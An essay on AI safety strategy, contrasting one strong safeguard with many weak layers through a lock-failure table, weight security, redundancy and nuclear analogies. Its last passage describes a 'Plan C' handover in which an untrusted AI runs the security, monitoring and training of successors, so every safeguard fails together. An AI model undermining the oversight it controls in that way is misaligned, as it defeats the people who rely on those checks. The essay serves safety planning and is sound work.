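The main argument for one strong safeguard is OscarD's point that some attackers can get past any number of weak ones. In a comment on his essay, Chris Leong compared the weakest plans to putting six children in front of a tank and calling it defense in depth.

Suppose three ordinary locks cost the same as one very good lock. The numbers are invented, and the locks fail independently.

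| Attacker | Gets past each ordinary lock | Gets past all three | Gets past the very good lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 20% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Hostile state | 90% | 73% | 10% |

One very good lock and several weaker ones work about equally well against criminals, but the very good lock works far better against a state. That makes model weights the clearest AI case for a single strong safeguard.

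The right number of layers can also depend on the budget. OscarD thinks that someone with only one researcher to assign may do better to build one layer well. Extra layers also make a system harder to understand and give attackers more connections to exploit. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish useful duplication from wasteful duplication under a fixed budget. The American nuclear triad delivers warheads in three very different ways (bombers, submarines and land-based missiles), and any one of them could do massive damage alone. In the 1950s, however, the Air Force and the Army developed separate medium-range missiles that one general called "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". A company that paid two teams to develop nearly identical training methods would be duplicating work in the same wasteful way.

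OscarD would much rather have one strong, simple argument that a superintelligence is aligned, with steps people can check, than many vague ones. He also worries that alignment looks so difficult that researchers will build lots of small defenses instead of attempting it. But he admits that strong, simple arguments are hard to find and that even a good one may contain an unnoticed flaw. Weaker layers also have some value against a strong attacker, because they can delay it or raise an alarm.

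Independent layers may not be possible for the handover in Plan C. Before it, people can still compare the AI's work with other evidence and switch it off. Afterward, the AI runs the security, does the monitoring and trains its own successors, so if it can't be trusted, all of those safeguards fail together. Nuclear engineers face the same problem with the reactor vessel, and they concentrate on preventing a rupture. The equivalent for an AI company would be to hand over as late as its lead allows, and to put more effort into testing that decision than into any layer the AI would end up running.
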